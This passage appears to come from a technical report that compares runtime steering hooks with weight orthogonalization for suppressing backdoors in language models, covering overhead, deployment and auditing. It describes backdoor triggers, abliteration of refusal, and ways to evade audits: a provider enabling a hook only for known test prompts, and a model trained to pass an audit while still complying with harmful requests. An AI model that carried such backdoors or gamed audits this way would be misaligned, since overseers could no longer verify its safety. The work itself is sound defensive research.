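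A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 16 billion for a model with 8 billion parameters. The hooks add less than 0.01% to that.

The GPU also has to move data, which usually limits speed more than arithmetic does. To produce one token with an 8-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format, the GPU reads about 16 GB of weights. The hooks add about 1 MB by reading and writing the token's 8 KB vector at 65 places. This is negligible unless the server handles many requests together, because the requests share one reading of the weights but each has its own vector. With 256 requests, the hooks move about 270 MB per step, or 1.7% as much as the weights.

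### Why measured slowdowns are larger

A GPU runs small programs called kernels, and the CPU normally has to launch each one. If each projection needs three kernels and each launch takes 5 microseconds, the 65 projections add about 1 millisecond per token, however little arithmetic they do. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured about 15 milliseconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100, a data-centre GPU, so the projections would slow that model by about 7%.

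Serving software avoids most kernel launches by using CUDA graphs, which record the sequence of kernels once and replay it without the CPU. An ordinary Python hook runs on the CPU, so it does not run during a replay. Some tools therefore turn the graphs off for the entire server. In Chen's tests, graphs made the H100 1.26 times as fast but the L4, a slower GPU, only 1.03 times as fast, because the L4 spends most of its time waiting for memory.

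Full serving engines can slow down much more. *ProbeX*, a safety-monitoring project, measured the time per token with one request at a time. Turning graphs off to allow a standard hook increased this time by 194% in vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, and by 76% in SGLang, another engine. A hook recorded inside the graph added about 0%. The test only read activations, but a standard steering hook would also require turning graphs off.

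Hooks can also block compiler optimisations. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* that a compiler often merges neighbouring operations so that intermediate results never reach the GPU's main memory. A hook between two such operations forces the GPU to write the intermediate result there. Their graph-compatible tool for reading activations slowed batch processing by 0.4% to 6.8%.

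Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, compared the speed of a 1.5-billion-parameter model in vLLM with and without a steering vector added at all 28 layers. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026), in *OrigaMI*, built steering into vLLM's recorded graphs and tested four kinds of steering on Llama-3.1-8B, including one based on a single refusal direction at every layer. They also ran all four in EasySteer's general mode, which turns graphs off.

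| Test | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| EasySteer, many requests, up to 2,048 tokens each | 6.5% |
| EasySteer, many requests, up to 128 tokens each | 12.3% |
| EasySteer, one request at a time, up to 2,048 tokens | 16.2% |
| EasySteer, one request at a time, up to 128 tokens | 21.3% |
| OrigaMI, four kinds of steering | At most 6% |
| EasySteer without graphs, same four kinds | 56–82% |

The two sets of EasySteer figures probably differ because they use different baselines. Xu and colleagues' unsteered model produced 68 tokens per second on a GPU with enough memory bandwidth to read the model's weights about 200 times a second. That suggests their baseline also ran without graphs, in which case the comparison left out the largest source of slowdown. Blum and colleagues compared each system with vLLM running graphs as usual.

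EasySteer has since gained a mode that keeps simple single-vector steering inside the graph, and Blum and colleagues found its overhead similar to their own. More complex interventions split the graph into pieces, which reduces throughput by up to 39%. A projection after every write would probably add somewhat more overhead than the 6% in the table, since the refusal test used only one intervention per layer.

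A defender with current software should therefore expect to lose a few percent. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in from IBM and outside contributors that now records steering inside the graphs by default. It also notes that vLLM gives no access to these activations without a plug-in. According to *ProbeX*, vLLM and SGLang pass the residual stream between layers as two vectors whose sum is the stream. A hook that projects b out of only one vector leaves part of b in the stream.

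### Defences that run a second model

Some runtime defences need far more computation and memory because they run a second model. *CleanGen* (2024) compares the probability that the suspect model assigns to each token with the probability from a smaller reference model. If the suspect model's probability is much higher, the token is replaced with one generated by the reference model. Even a reference model with 1 billion parameters adds about 2 billion operations per token, nearly 2,000 times as many as the projection hooks, and takes up about 2 GB of memory.

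In return, the defender needs neither the trigger nor a direction. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) tested CleanGen on Llama 2 and measured an ASR of 0% for all three attacks, with little change in performance on clean prompts. But the test used a clean model adapted to the same task as the reference, and a defender may not have one. *CROW* reports less consistent results, with an ASR of up to 67% after CleanGen on a backdoor that makes the model refuse requests.

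*ConfGuard* (2025) detects a backdoor's output without a second model, by sliding a window over the generated tokens. Response time was almost the same as with no defence. The other detectors in the paper's comparison all needed an auxiliary model and extra GPU memory.

### What a weight edit costs once

Both methods need a direction, and estimating it takes the same amount of compute for either. Kim and colleagues used 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger. If the 200 responses average 200 tokens, the model must generate 40,000 tokens, which would take about 10 minutes at the speed Chen measured on the H100, and much less if the prompts are run in batches.

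The edit itself takes even less compute. Orthogonalizing a matrix takes about four operations per weight. In Llama-3.1-8B, the embedding and the attention and MLP output matrices hold about 2.9 billion weights, so editing them all takes about 12 billion operations, fewer than the model needs to generate one token. Runtime hooks would use the same number of operations after about 11,000 tokens.

Other one-time defences also ran quickly. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* reports about 50 seconds on one consumer GPU for a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images and text, about as long as the undefended model took to answer 34 queries. Against one attack, two defences that intervene on every query left ASRs of 50.0% and 11.7%. The defence in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* needs two rounds of fine-tuning and took less than 9 minutes on one GPU.

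Testing is likely to take longer than any of this. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a refusal direction from reasoning models at runtime, scores on harmless reasoning tasks typically fell by 5% to 30% of their original value. Removing a backdoor direction may do less damage, but a defender has to check, and a runtime hook needs the same tests as a weight edit. The edit also requires storing and distributing a new checkpoint, which takes another 16 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model.

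### Switching off, adjusting and updating

| Task | Hook | Edited checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off | Disable it on the running server | Load the original weights |
| Change the strength | Change one number | Make a new edit |
| Limit to some requests | Select requests within a batch | Run a second copy of the model |
| Roll back | Remove the hook | Keep the original, or a record of the change |
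| Handle a second trigger | Add a vector | Edit again and redistribute |
| Ship | Kilobytes to about a megabyte | The whole checkpoint |

OrigaMI can turn an intervention on or off in microseconds. Restarting vLLM took 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B and 60 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter model, and the server answered no requests during the restart. A provider with several servers can restart them in turn, so the downtime is mostly an inconvenience.

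Several tools can also steer some requests without affecting others in the same batch. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in for models of up to a trillion parameters, tracks which tokens belong to which request and steers only the tokens in the selected requests. A defender can therefore test the intervention by sending the same prompt with and without steering.

Runtime steering conflicts with prefix caching, in which a server saves its work on the start of a prompt and reuses it for later prompts that begin the same way. If an unsteered request fills the cache with a passage that contains the trigger, a later request with the steering hook on reuses the saved results, so information about the trigger reaches it without passing through the hook. OrigaMI does not yet support different interventions for requests that share a cached prefix. The defender can keep separate caches or recompute the prompt, but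 in a *ProbeX* test with many shared prefixes, recomputing cut throughput by a factor of about 2.2.

Undoing an edit requires data saved beforehand. Full projection removes the row bᵀW, which was (2.2, 3.8) in the earlier example, and nobody can recover it from the edited matrix alone. A defender who saved that row can add b(bᵀW) back to get the original matrix, apart from rounding. For Llama-3.1-8B, the saved rows and directions take up about 2 MB.

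The weight edit can also be stored in the same 2 MB. The change to each matrix is −b(bᵀW), which fits in a rank-1 LoRA adapter, and some serving systems can choose a different adapter for each request. An edit stored this way is nearly as easy to switch on or off as a hook, and as easy as a hook to leave out. Comparing ways to adapt models, Ostermann and colleagues rate adapters and steering as reversible and full fine-tuning as hard to reverse.

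Suiche contrasts a 20 KB vector with a 157 GB checkpoint that every user would have to download again. That download is needed only if the edited weights are distributed as a finished file. A recipient could instead use the vector to edit the weights once, when the model loads, and then run the model at full speed. Sharing a vector carries a risk, because some software is built to add vectors and will load a projection direction without any error. Adding b would push every clean prompt towards the backdoor, so Suiche's file format specifies which operation to use. Shared steering vectors can also be tampered with. In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found no signatures or hash checks in the eight open-source steering libraries they audited.

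A second trigger may have its own direction, c. Removing b and then c can put some of b back if the two are not perpendicular. For example, suppose b = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and c = (0, 0.6, 0.8), and removing b has left (−1.6, 1.2, 1). This vector has a component of 1.52 along c. Subtracting 1.52c gives (−1.6, 0.288, −0.216), which has a component of about −0.73 along b. The defender can avoid this by subtracting from c its component along b, rescaling the result to length 1, and projecting out that vector instead of c. The correction works for both hooks and weights, and a defender can apply it to a model that already has the first edit.

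Each extra direction makes hooks slower. With three vectors at every layer, EasySteer lost 9.4% of throughput on long batched answers instead of 6.5%. The edited model runs at full speed no matter how many directions the defender removes, but each removal requires more testing and another release.

### A provider serving through an API

Either method keeps the backdoor suppressed for customers who can only send prompts. The provider's engineers can undo steering by disabling the hook, and orthogonalization by deploying the old checkpoint.

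An accident seems more likely than sabotage, and hooks leave more room for accidents. A new server may start without the plug-in, or the engine may replay a graph recorded before the hook was added. A request's settings can also exclude it from an active intervention in OrigaMI, or change the intervention's strength and layers in vLLM Hook. A provider that passed customers' settings straight to the engine would let customers turn the intervention off.

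A hook lets a provider act as soon as it has a direction, without taking the model down for retraining, which Ko and colleagues argue would badly disrupt the people who depend on it. But if the hook reduces throughput by 5%, the provider needs about 53 extra GPUs for every 1,000 for as long as the hook runs. A provider would probably do best to attach a hook first and replace it with a tested weight edit later. A provider that lets customers fine-tune the model also has to protect each adapter they add.

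### An open-weight release

A publisher that releases weights for download does not control what software people run them in. Recipients may use an engine that doesn't support steering, convert the file to another format, or not know that the model needs a steering hook, so only a weight edit keeps the backdoor suppressed by default.

Any recipient can still undo the edit by training the model further or going back to an unedited copy. A publisher that has already released the backdoored version can withdraw the file but not the copies people have downloaded. The publisher should also keep the 2 MB record of the change private, because anyone with that record and the edited model can restore the backdoor without training.

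Releasing the correction as a separate adapter or vector would save recipients a large download, but the main file in circulation would still be the backdoored checkpoint. That makes it a poor choice unless the publisher controls the software that loads the checkpoint.

### A company running someone else's checkpoint

A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers can use either method. The company's staff can later undo the intervention, but the publisher cannot. A routine update may also undo it accidentally. Installing a new version of the model replaces the orthogonalized weights and so removes the edit, while a runtime steering hook stays attached but may use a direction that is out of date.

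The choice may depend on which copy of the model the company has and where it runs. If the company has only a quantized copy, a steering hook is probably the better option. If it rents a hosting service that runs an unmodified engine, it may be able to upload an edited checkpoint but not install a hook. The host could then restore the backdoor only by loading a different file.

If the company doesn't know the trigger and has no reliable direction to remove, it could protect itself in the meantime with a defence such as CleanGen. This would cost much more to run and require a reference model that the company trusts.

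If the company has a direction, it can edit the weights and also keep a runtime hook to remove any part of b that rounding or a new adapter brings back. The hook reduces throughput by a few percent.

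## What an auditor can check under each method

An auditor has to confirm that the suppression is in place, which is easier with weight orthogonalization because anyone with a copy of the edited weights can measure the change. The auditor also has to confirm that the suppression works, which is easier with runtime steering because they can switch off the steering hook and see whether the backdoor comes back.

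### What each method leaves behind

With the hook off, the auditor has the original backdoored model. They can confirm that the reported trigger works, measure the ASR without the defence, estimate b again and look for other triggers.

After a weight edit, a normal answer to a triggered prompt may mean that the edit worked or that someone recorded the wrong trigger. An auditor can't tell which from the edited file alone. A publisher who edits the weights should therefore keep a restricted copy of the original for auditors, with its hash (a short fingerprint of the file's contents), the direction b and some of the original model's answers to triggered prompts.

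The edited weights file still contains some evidence of the backdoor. Orthogonalization changes only the matrices that write to the residual stream, so the matrices that read from it keep any information about the trigger that training encoded in them. The edited model may no longer detect the trigger when it runs, though, because those matrices may depend on signals that earlier layers no longer write.

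Experiments on other interventions suggest that a model can still recognize a trigger after the backdoor behaviour is suppressed. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced a trigger that switches an 8-billion-parameter model from English to French. The first 10% to 20% of the layers assemble the trigger, the middle layers carry the signal, and the last layer's MLP turns it into French words. Blocking a later stage could leave the first one working. *LLM Forensics*, which studied the same family of models, also found that detecting the trigger and controlling the behaviour are at least partly separate.

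Fu and Gao's result is closer to weight orthogonalization, since a poisoned adapter still responded to its trigger after they projected out one direction. Whether this also happens in whole models is an open question. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) uses a design that could help test this. It plants eight backdoors, removes one at a time, and measures both the attack success rate and the model's activations on the trigger. The same two measurements on an orthogonalized model would show whether it still detects the trigger.

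### Checking an edit when b is known

If the publisher discloses b, the auditor can compute bᵀW for every writer. In the running example, the original matrix gives (2.2, 3.8) and the edited one gives (0, 0). In a real file, rounding keeps the result from being exactly zero, so the auditor needs a baseline, such as the length of vᵀW for a few hundred random directions v. A fully edited writer should fall far below all of them. A partial edit of strength a leaves 1 − a of the original component, which may not stand out from the random baseline.

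The publisher also has to say which matrices it edited and which direction it orthogonalized them against. NEEDLE would pass this check only in layers 12 to 34, and only with each layer's own direction b. An auditor who used one direction for the whole model would wrongly conclude that the edit had failed.

How well an auditor can estimate b from a finished model depends on how easy b is to extract. In *LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases*, Truong made the refusal direction harder to find by changing both the weights that write to the residual stream and the weights that read from it, so that the model behaved almost as before. The defence reduced the effect of abliteration on two models but made one of them noticeably less capable. A similar change could in principle hide a backdoor's direction from an auditor, though Truong studied only refusal.

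### Comparing with the original checkpoint

With the original weights, the auditor doesn't need to be told b. Orthogonalization changes a matrix by

W′ − W = −b(bᵀW)

In the running example, W has rows (1, 1) and (2, 4), and W′ has rows (−0.32, −1.28) and (0.24, 0.96). The columns of W′ − W are (−1.32, −1.76) and (−2.28, −3.04), which are −2.2 and −3.8 times b = (0.6, 0.8), so the difference has rank one. For a full-sized matrix, the auditor can recover b, up to its sign, by applying a singular value decomposition to the difference, which splits it into directions ordered by strength. The auditor can then check that every listed writer gives the expected direction and that nothing else in the file has changed.

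Some legitimate edits do not change the weights along b alone. The main step of NEEDLE changes each matrix along u, the part of b outside the refusal subspace, so comparing the weights before and after the edit reveals u instead of b. Its correction can add as many as four more directions to the change in each MLP output matrix.

A clean rank-one difference shows that somebody removed a direction, but not that it belonged to a backdoor. A publisher could remove refusal and call the edit a backdoor repair. The auditor should therefore compare the recovered direction with the model's refusal directions, allowing for the overlap with them that Kim and colleagues found in genuine backdoors. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can also plant a backdoor by storing steering effects in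 weights.

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, tested this kind of comparison on public models, looking for removed refusal and not for backdoors. One signal was the share of the weight change that lies along its strongest direction:

E = σ₁² / Σσᵢ²

where the σ's are the strengths from the singular value decomposition. E is 1 for an exact orthogonalization and lower for a change spread over many directions. The other signal compared how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along the refusal direction in the two models. On 57 checkpoints without working refusal and 37 harmless edits, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.90 for the weight signal alone and 0.84 for the activation signal alone. When Hurtado set the threshold without using the model family under test, the audit caught 90% of the uncensored models and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless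 ones.

The comparison's reliability depends on the reference model. In one case, a clean but slightly wrong reference lowered E from 1.0 to 0.77, and the audit still detected the edit. But when Hurtado supplied an already abliterated model as the "original", the audit missed both checkpoints in the test. An auditor should therefore get the original from its publisher with a signed hash, not from whoever uploaded the edited copy. Hurtado also trained one small model to pass the audit while still answering harmful requests, so a pass doesn't rule out tampering by someone who knows the test.

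The weight signal also reached 1.0 for an edit that strengthened refusal. It shows that an edit took place, but an auditor needs other evidence to establish why it was made.

### Looking for an empty direction without the original

If no original is available, the auditor can look for a direction that no writer produces. The total amount that the writers put along a unit vector v is

Σ‖vᵀW‖² = vᵀ(ΣWWᵀ)v

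where the sums run over all writers, ideally after scaling them to the same size. The v that makes this smallest is the eigenvector of ΣWWᵀ with the smallest eigenvalue, which standard software can compute. If a complete edit removed a single direction, the eigenvalue should be close to zero and v should match b.

Checking a single matrix isn't enough to detect weight orthogonalization, because a matrix with k inputs can write in at most k independent directions. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, an expert whose output matrix has 2,048 inputs can't write to at least half of the dimensions, even if nobody has edited it. A direction that none of the model's matrices can write in would be much more suspicious.

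The search fails if the edit is partial or skips the embedding or some of the layers, because no direction is then left empty. If the edit uses a different b in each layer, each layer needs a separate search, with fewer matrices to rule out coincidences. If the edit removed several directions, the search identifies the space they span but not which of them belonged to the backdoor. No published work appears to test this search on a backdoor edit.

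A related experiment shows how much access to the original model can help. *Watch the Weights* (2025) flags prompts whose activations line up with the strongest directions of a fine-tune's weight change. After subtracting the original model's weights, it detected the backdoors in five poisoned models perfectly. Without the subtraction, it was still perfect on two, but on another it flagged only 6.7% of triggered prompts, compared with 9.7% of ordinary ones. The method looks for strong directions, so these results may not carry over to a search for an empty direction.

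### What weight checks miss

These checks cover only the matrices on the auditor's list. If both the edit and the list omit the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, the edit would look complete. Measuring the component along b in the residual stream on triggered prompts reveals the omission. Even a complete and intact edit doesn't guarantee that the behaviour is gone, since Glass and colleagues saw refusal return while the edit stayed in place.

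Files other than the weights also affect a model's behaviour. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared abliterated models with their originals by hashing every weight file, configuration, tokenizer and chat template (the text that a system wraps around each message). One abliterated model came with a different template, so the researchers had to discard a whole run. Such a difference could matter a great deal for a backdoor. For example, a template that inserts today's date could supply a trigger based on the year.

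Scanners that read activations also miss some edits. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) measured how many standard deviations separate a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Abliteration lowered this separation from 5.7 to 3.3 in a Llama model, but only from 4.7 to 4.5 in a Gemma model. Messenger counts the Gemma edit as caught by comparison with the clean original, although the average cosine between the two models' refusal directions was 0.83 and the cut-off was 0.8, so that detection looks marginal. Neither test caught a fine-tuned model that complied with 97% of harmful requests. These scanners never use a trigger, so they give no information about the backdoor itself, but they could help show whether a backdoor edit has damaged refusal.

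### Checking that a hook is running

A steering hook doesn't change the checkpoint, so a matching hash confirms only that the server loaded the backdoored model, not that the hook is active. After weight orthogonalization, the hash identifies the edited file that the auditor examined, but quantizing that file or converting it to another format changes the hash.

To check a hook, an auditor with server access needs to read the code that applies it and the configuration that sets its direction, operation, strength, layers and tokens. The auditor should also record activations just after the hook, where a full projection leaves no component along b. This confirms that the hook runs and that the software hasn't skipped it by replaying an older recorded graph.

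Every route to the model needs the same check. A provider may run backup servers, a batch service, internal tools and customers' fine-tuned versions, and any of these could load the checkpoint without the hook. Cached prompts and per-request settings can also bypass it. The simplest test is to send triggered prompts through each route. The prompts should be new, because some providers might treat known tests differently. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), which identifies models from their answers, assumes that a dishonest provider may recognise published audit prompts and send them to the genuine model. A provider could similarly run the hook only for known test prompts and leave it off for ordinary traffic to gain a few percent in throughput.

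A customer has fewer options. *From Models to Services* (2026) surveys ways to verify what a provider runs and finds only one that a customer can use alone. That method compares samples from the provider with samples from trusted weights, using about ten answers per prompt. It caught the typical change about three times in four (median power 77.4%). To check for a hook, the customer would need a reference model with the same hook.

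Clean prompts work poorly for this test because a good suppression method barely changes the model's answers to them. In some runs, NEEDLE's KL divergence from the backdoored model was 0.01. If a hook caused that much divergence at every token, even an ideal test using both models' probabilities would need about 700 tokens to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 (ln 1,000 is 6.9, and 6.9/0.01 = 690). A single triggered prompt could reveal a missing hook, but only if the customer knows the trigger.

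### Proofs and replays of the computation

Stronger checks need the provider's help. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) replay a provider's answers on a trusted copy with the same random seed. More than 98% of tokens match when both sides run the same model, and 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization almost perfectly. A version that compares compressed activations needed only two tokens. This version might work well for checking hooks, since a missing projection changes activations directly, but the published tests cover quantization and other serving errors.

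In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records activations and their hashes at the boundaries between blocks of layers. The client picks some blocks and recomputes them in trusted hardware, a protected area of a processor that the provider can't tamper with. If the client's version includes the hook and the provider's doesn't, the activations should disagree. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that trusted hardware moves the trust to the chip maker, since the client relies on the maker's keys and firmware.

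Song's own system avoids this with cryptographic proofs. The provider publishes a commitment that fixes the weights, number formats, hidden prompts, sampling rule and sequence of operations without revealing them, and can then prove that a particular answer came from that configuration. The commitment already covers an edited checkpoint's weights, but a steering hook would have to be included in the committed sequence of operations.

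By default, Song's system tolerates errors in operations that account for up to just under half of the total compute, because it is designed to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model. The hook's projections account for less than 0.01% of the arithmetic, so omitting them may not exceed that threshold. Song's accounting includes later operations that depend on an error, which might push a missing hook over the threshold, but nobody has tested this. The proofs are also slow, taking 450 seconds of GPU time for one response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

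### A behavioural test for both methods

The auditor also has to test the model's behaviour, because a correct weight edit or a running steering hook doesn't prove that the backdoor is suppressed. The same test works for both methods.

| Prompts | Measurements | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| With the original trigger | ASR, and similarity to the answer without the trigger | The suppression is missing or too weak |
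| With altered triggers | The same | The backdoor responds to variants that the edit or hook doesn't cover |
| Clean | Accuracy, and KL divergence from the model without the suppression | The suppression changes normal behaviour |
| Harmful requests without a trigger | Refusal rate | The suppression has weakened refusal |

Bullwinkel and colleagues make altered triggers by taking random subsets of the original trigger's tokens. A single token from the five-token trigger "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" activated the backdoor about half the time in a 270-million-parameter model. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more tokens, and Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive. The auditor should also try other words and move the trigger around, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that the trigger's position made little difference. A backdoor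 that doesn't respond to altered triggers isn't necessarily weaker, because an attacker can train it to respond only to the exact phrase.

The number of prompts tested limits how low an ASR an auditor can confirm. If none of 100 triggered prompts produces the behaviour, the true ASR could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out an ASR above 0.1% takes about 3,000 triggered prompts, with none producing the behaviour.

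The auditor should repeat the test after every fine-tune, merge or quantization, whichever method the defender uses. Fine-tuning can restore a behaviour by another route, and quantization can cause leakage. Merging can undo part of an edit exactly. The average of an edited matrix and its unedited original is

½(W − bbᵀW) + ½W = W − ½bbᵀW

which is a partial edit at half strength. A hook on the merged model would still remove the whole component. A hook also needs a new test after each update to the serving software, even if nobody has touched the weights.

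If a company fine-tunes a model after orthogonalizing its weights, the model's KL divergence from the original reflects both the edit and the fine-tuning. To separate the two effects, the company would have to give an unedited copy the same training. If the company uses a steering hook instead, the auditor can switch the hook off and compare the same weights with and without it.

### Scanning an edited model for triggers

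Some trigger scanners probably stop working on an edited model. In its last step, the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues accepts a candidate trigger only if it changes the model's output enough. The true trigger no longer does this after a successful edit, so the scanner would probably report the model as clean even if much of the backdoor remained in the weights.

The earlier steps might still find something. The edited model may leak parts of memorised training examples, including the trigger, though probably without the bad answers. Two of the scanner's three ranking signals depend on a change in the output, but the third, low attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger, could survive the edit. An auditor could therefore examine the top candidates even if they have no visible effect. With a hook, the auditor doesn't need to do this, because they can scan with the hook off and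 then try each candidate with it on. Nobody appears to have run a scanner before and after an edit, so all of this is inference.

Khilar's scan should give the same result before and after weight orthogonalization, including the same mistakes. It uses activations from the trusted base model to measure how fine-tuning changed the MLP input matrices. Orthogonalizing the matrices that write to the residual stream changes neither those activations nor the input matrices.

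*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways to find backdoors by contrasting a suspect model with its base. One method ranks tokens by how strongly the fine-tuned readers respond to them, and it too should still work after a writer edit. It ranked the trigger first or second when the hidden behaviour didn't dominate the training data, but it ranked the trigger just as high in control models trained on the same prompts with normal answers. A high rank therefore shows that the model learned to read a phrase, and the auditor still has to test whether the phrase does anything. Because it may do nothing in an edited model, that test again requires the original model or a hook that can be switched off.

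Their best method works on the writers. It takes the strongest directions in the weight difference and translates them into words, and a word describing the backdoor's behaviour was among the first ten in 11 of 12 settings. An edit could make this easier. If W₀ is the base model's matrix and Δ is what the poisoned fine-tune added, the edited model differs from the base by

(Δ − bbᵀΔ) − bbᵀW₀

The last term lies entirely along b, and it may well be the strongest part of the difference because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. Kim and colleagues found that b can translate into words from the backdoor's output, so an auditor who has the clean base model might learn from the edit what the backdoor used to do.
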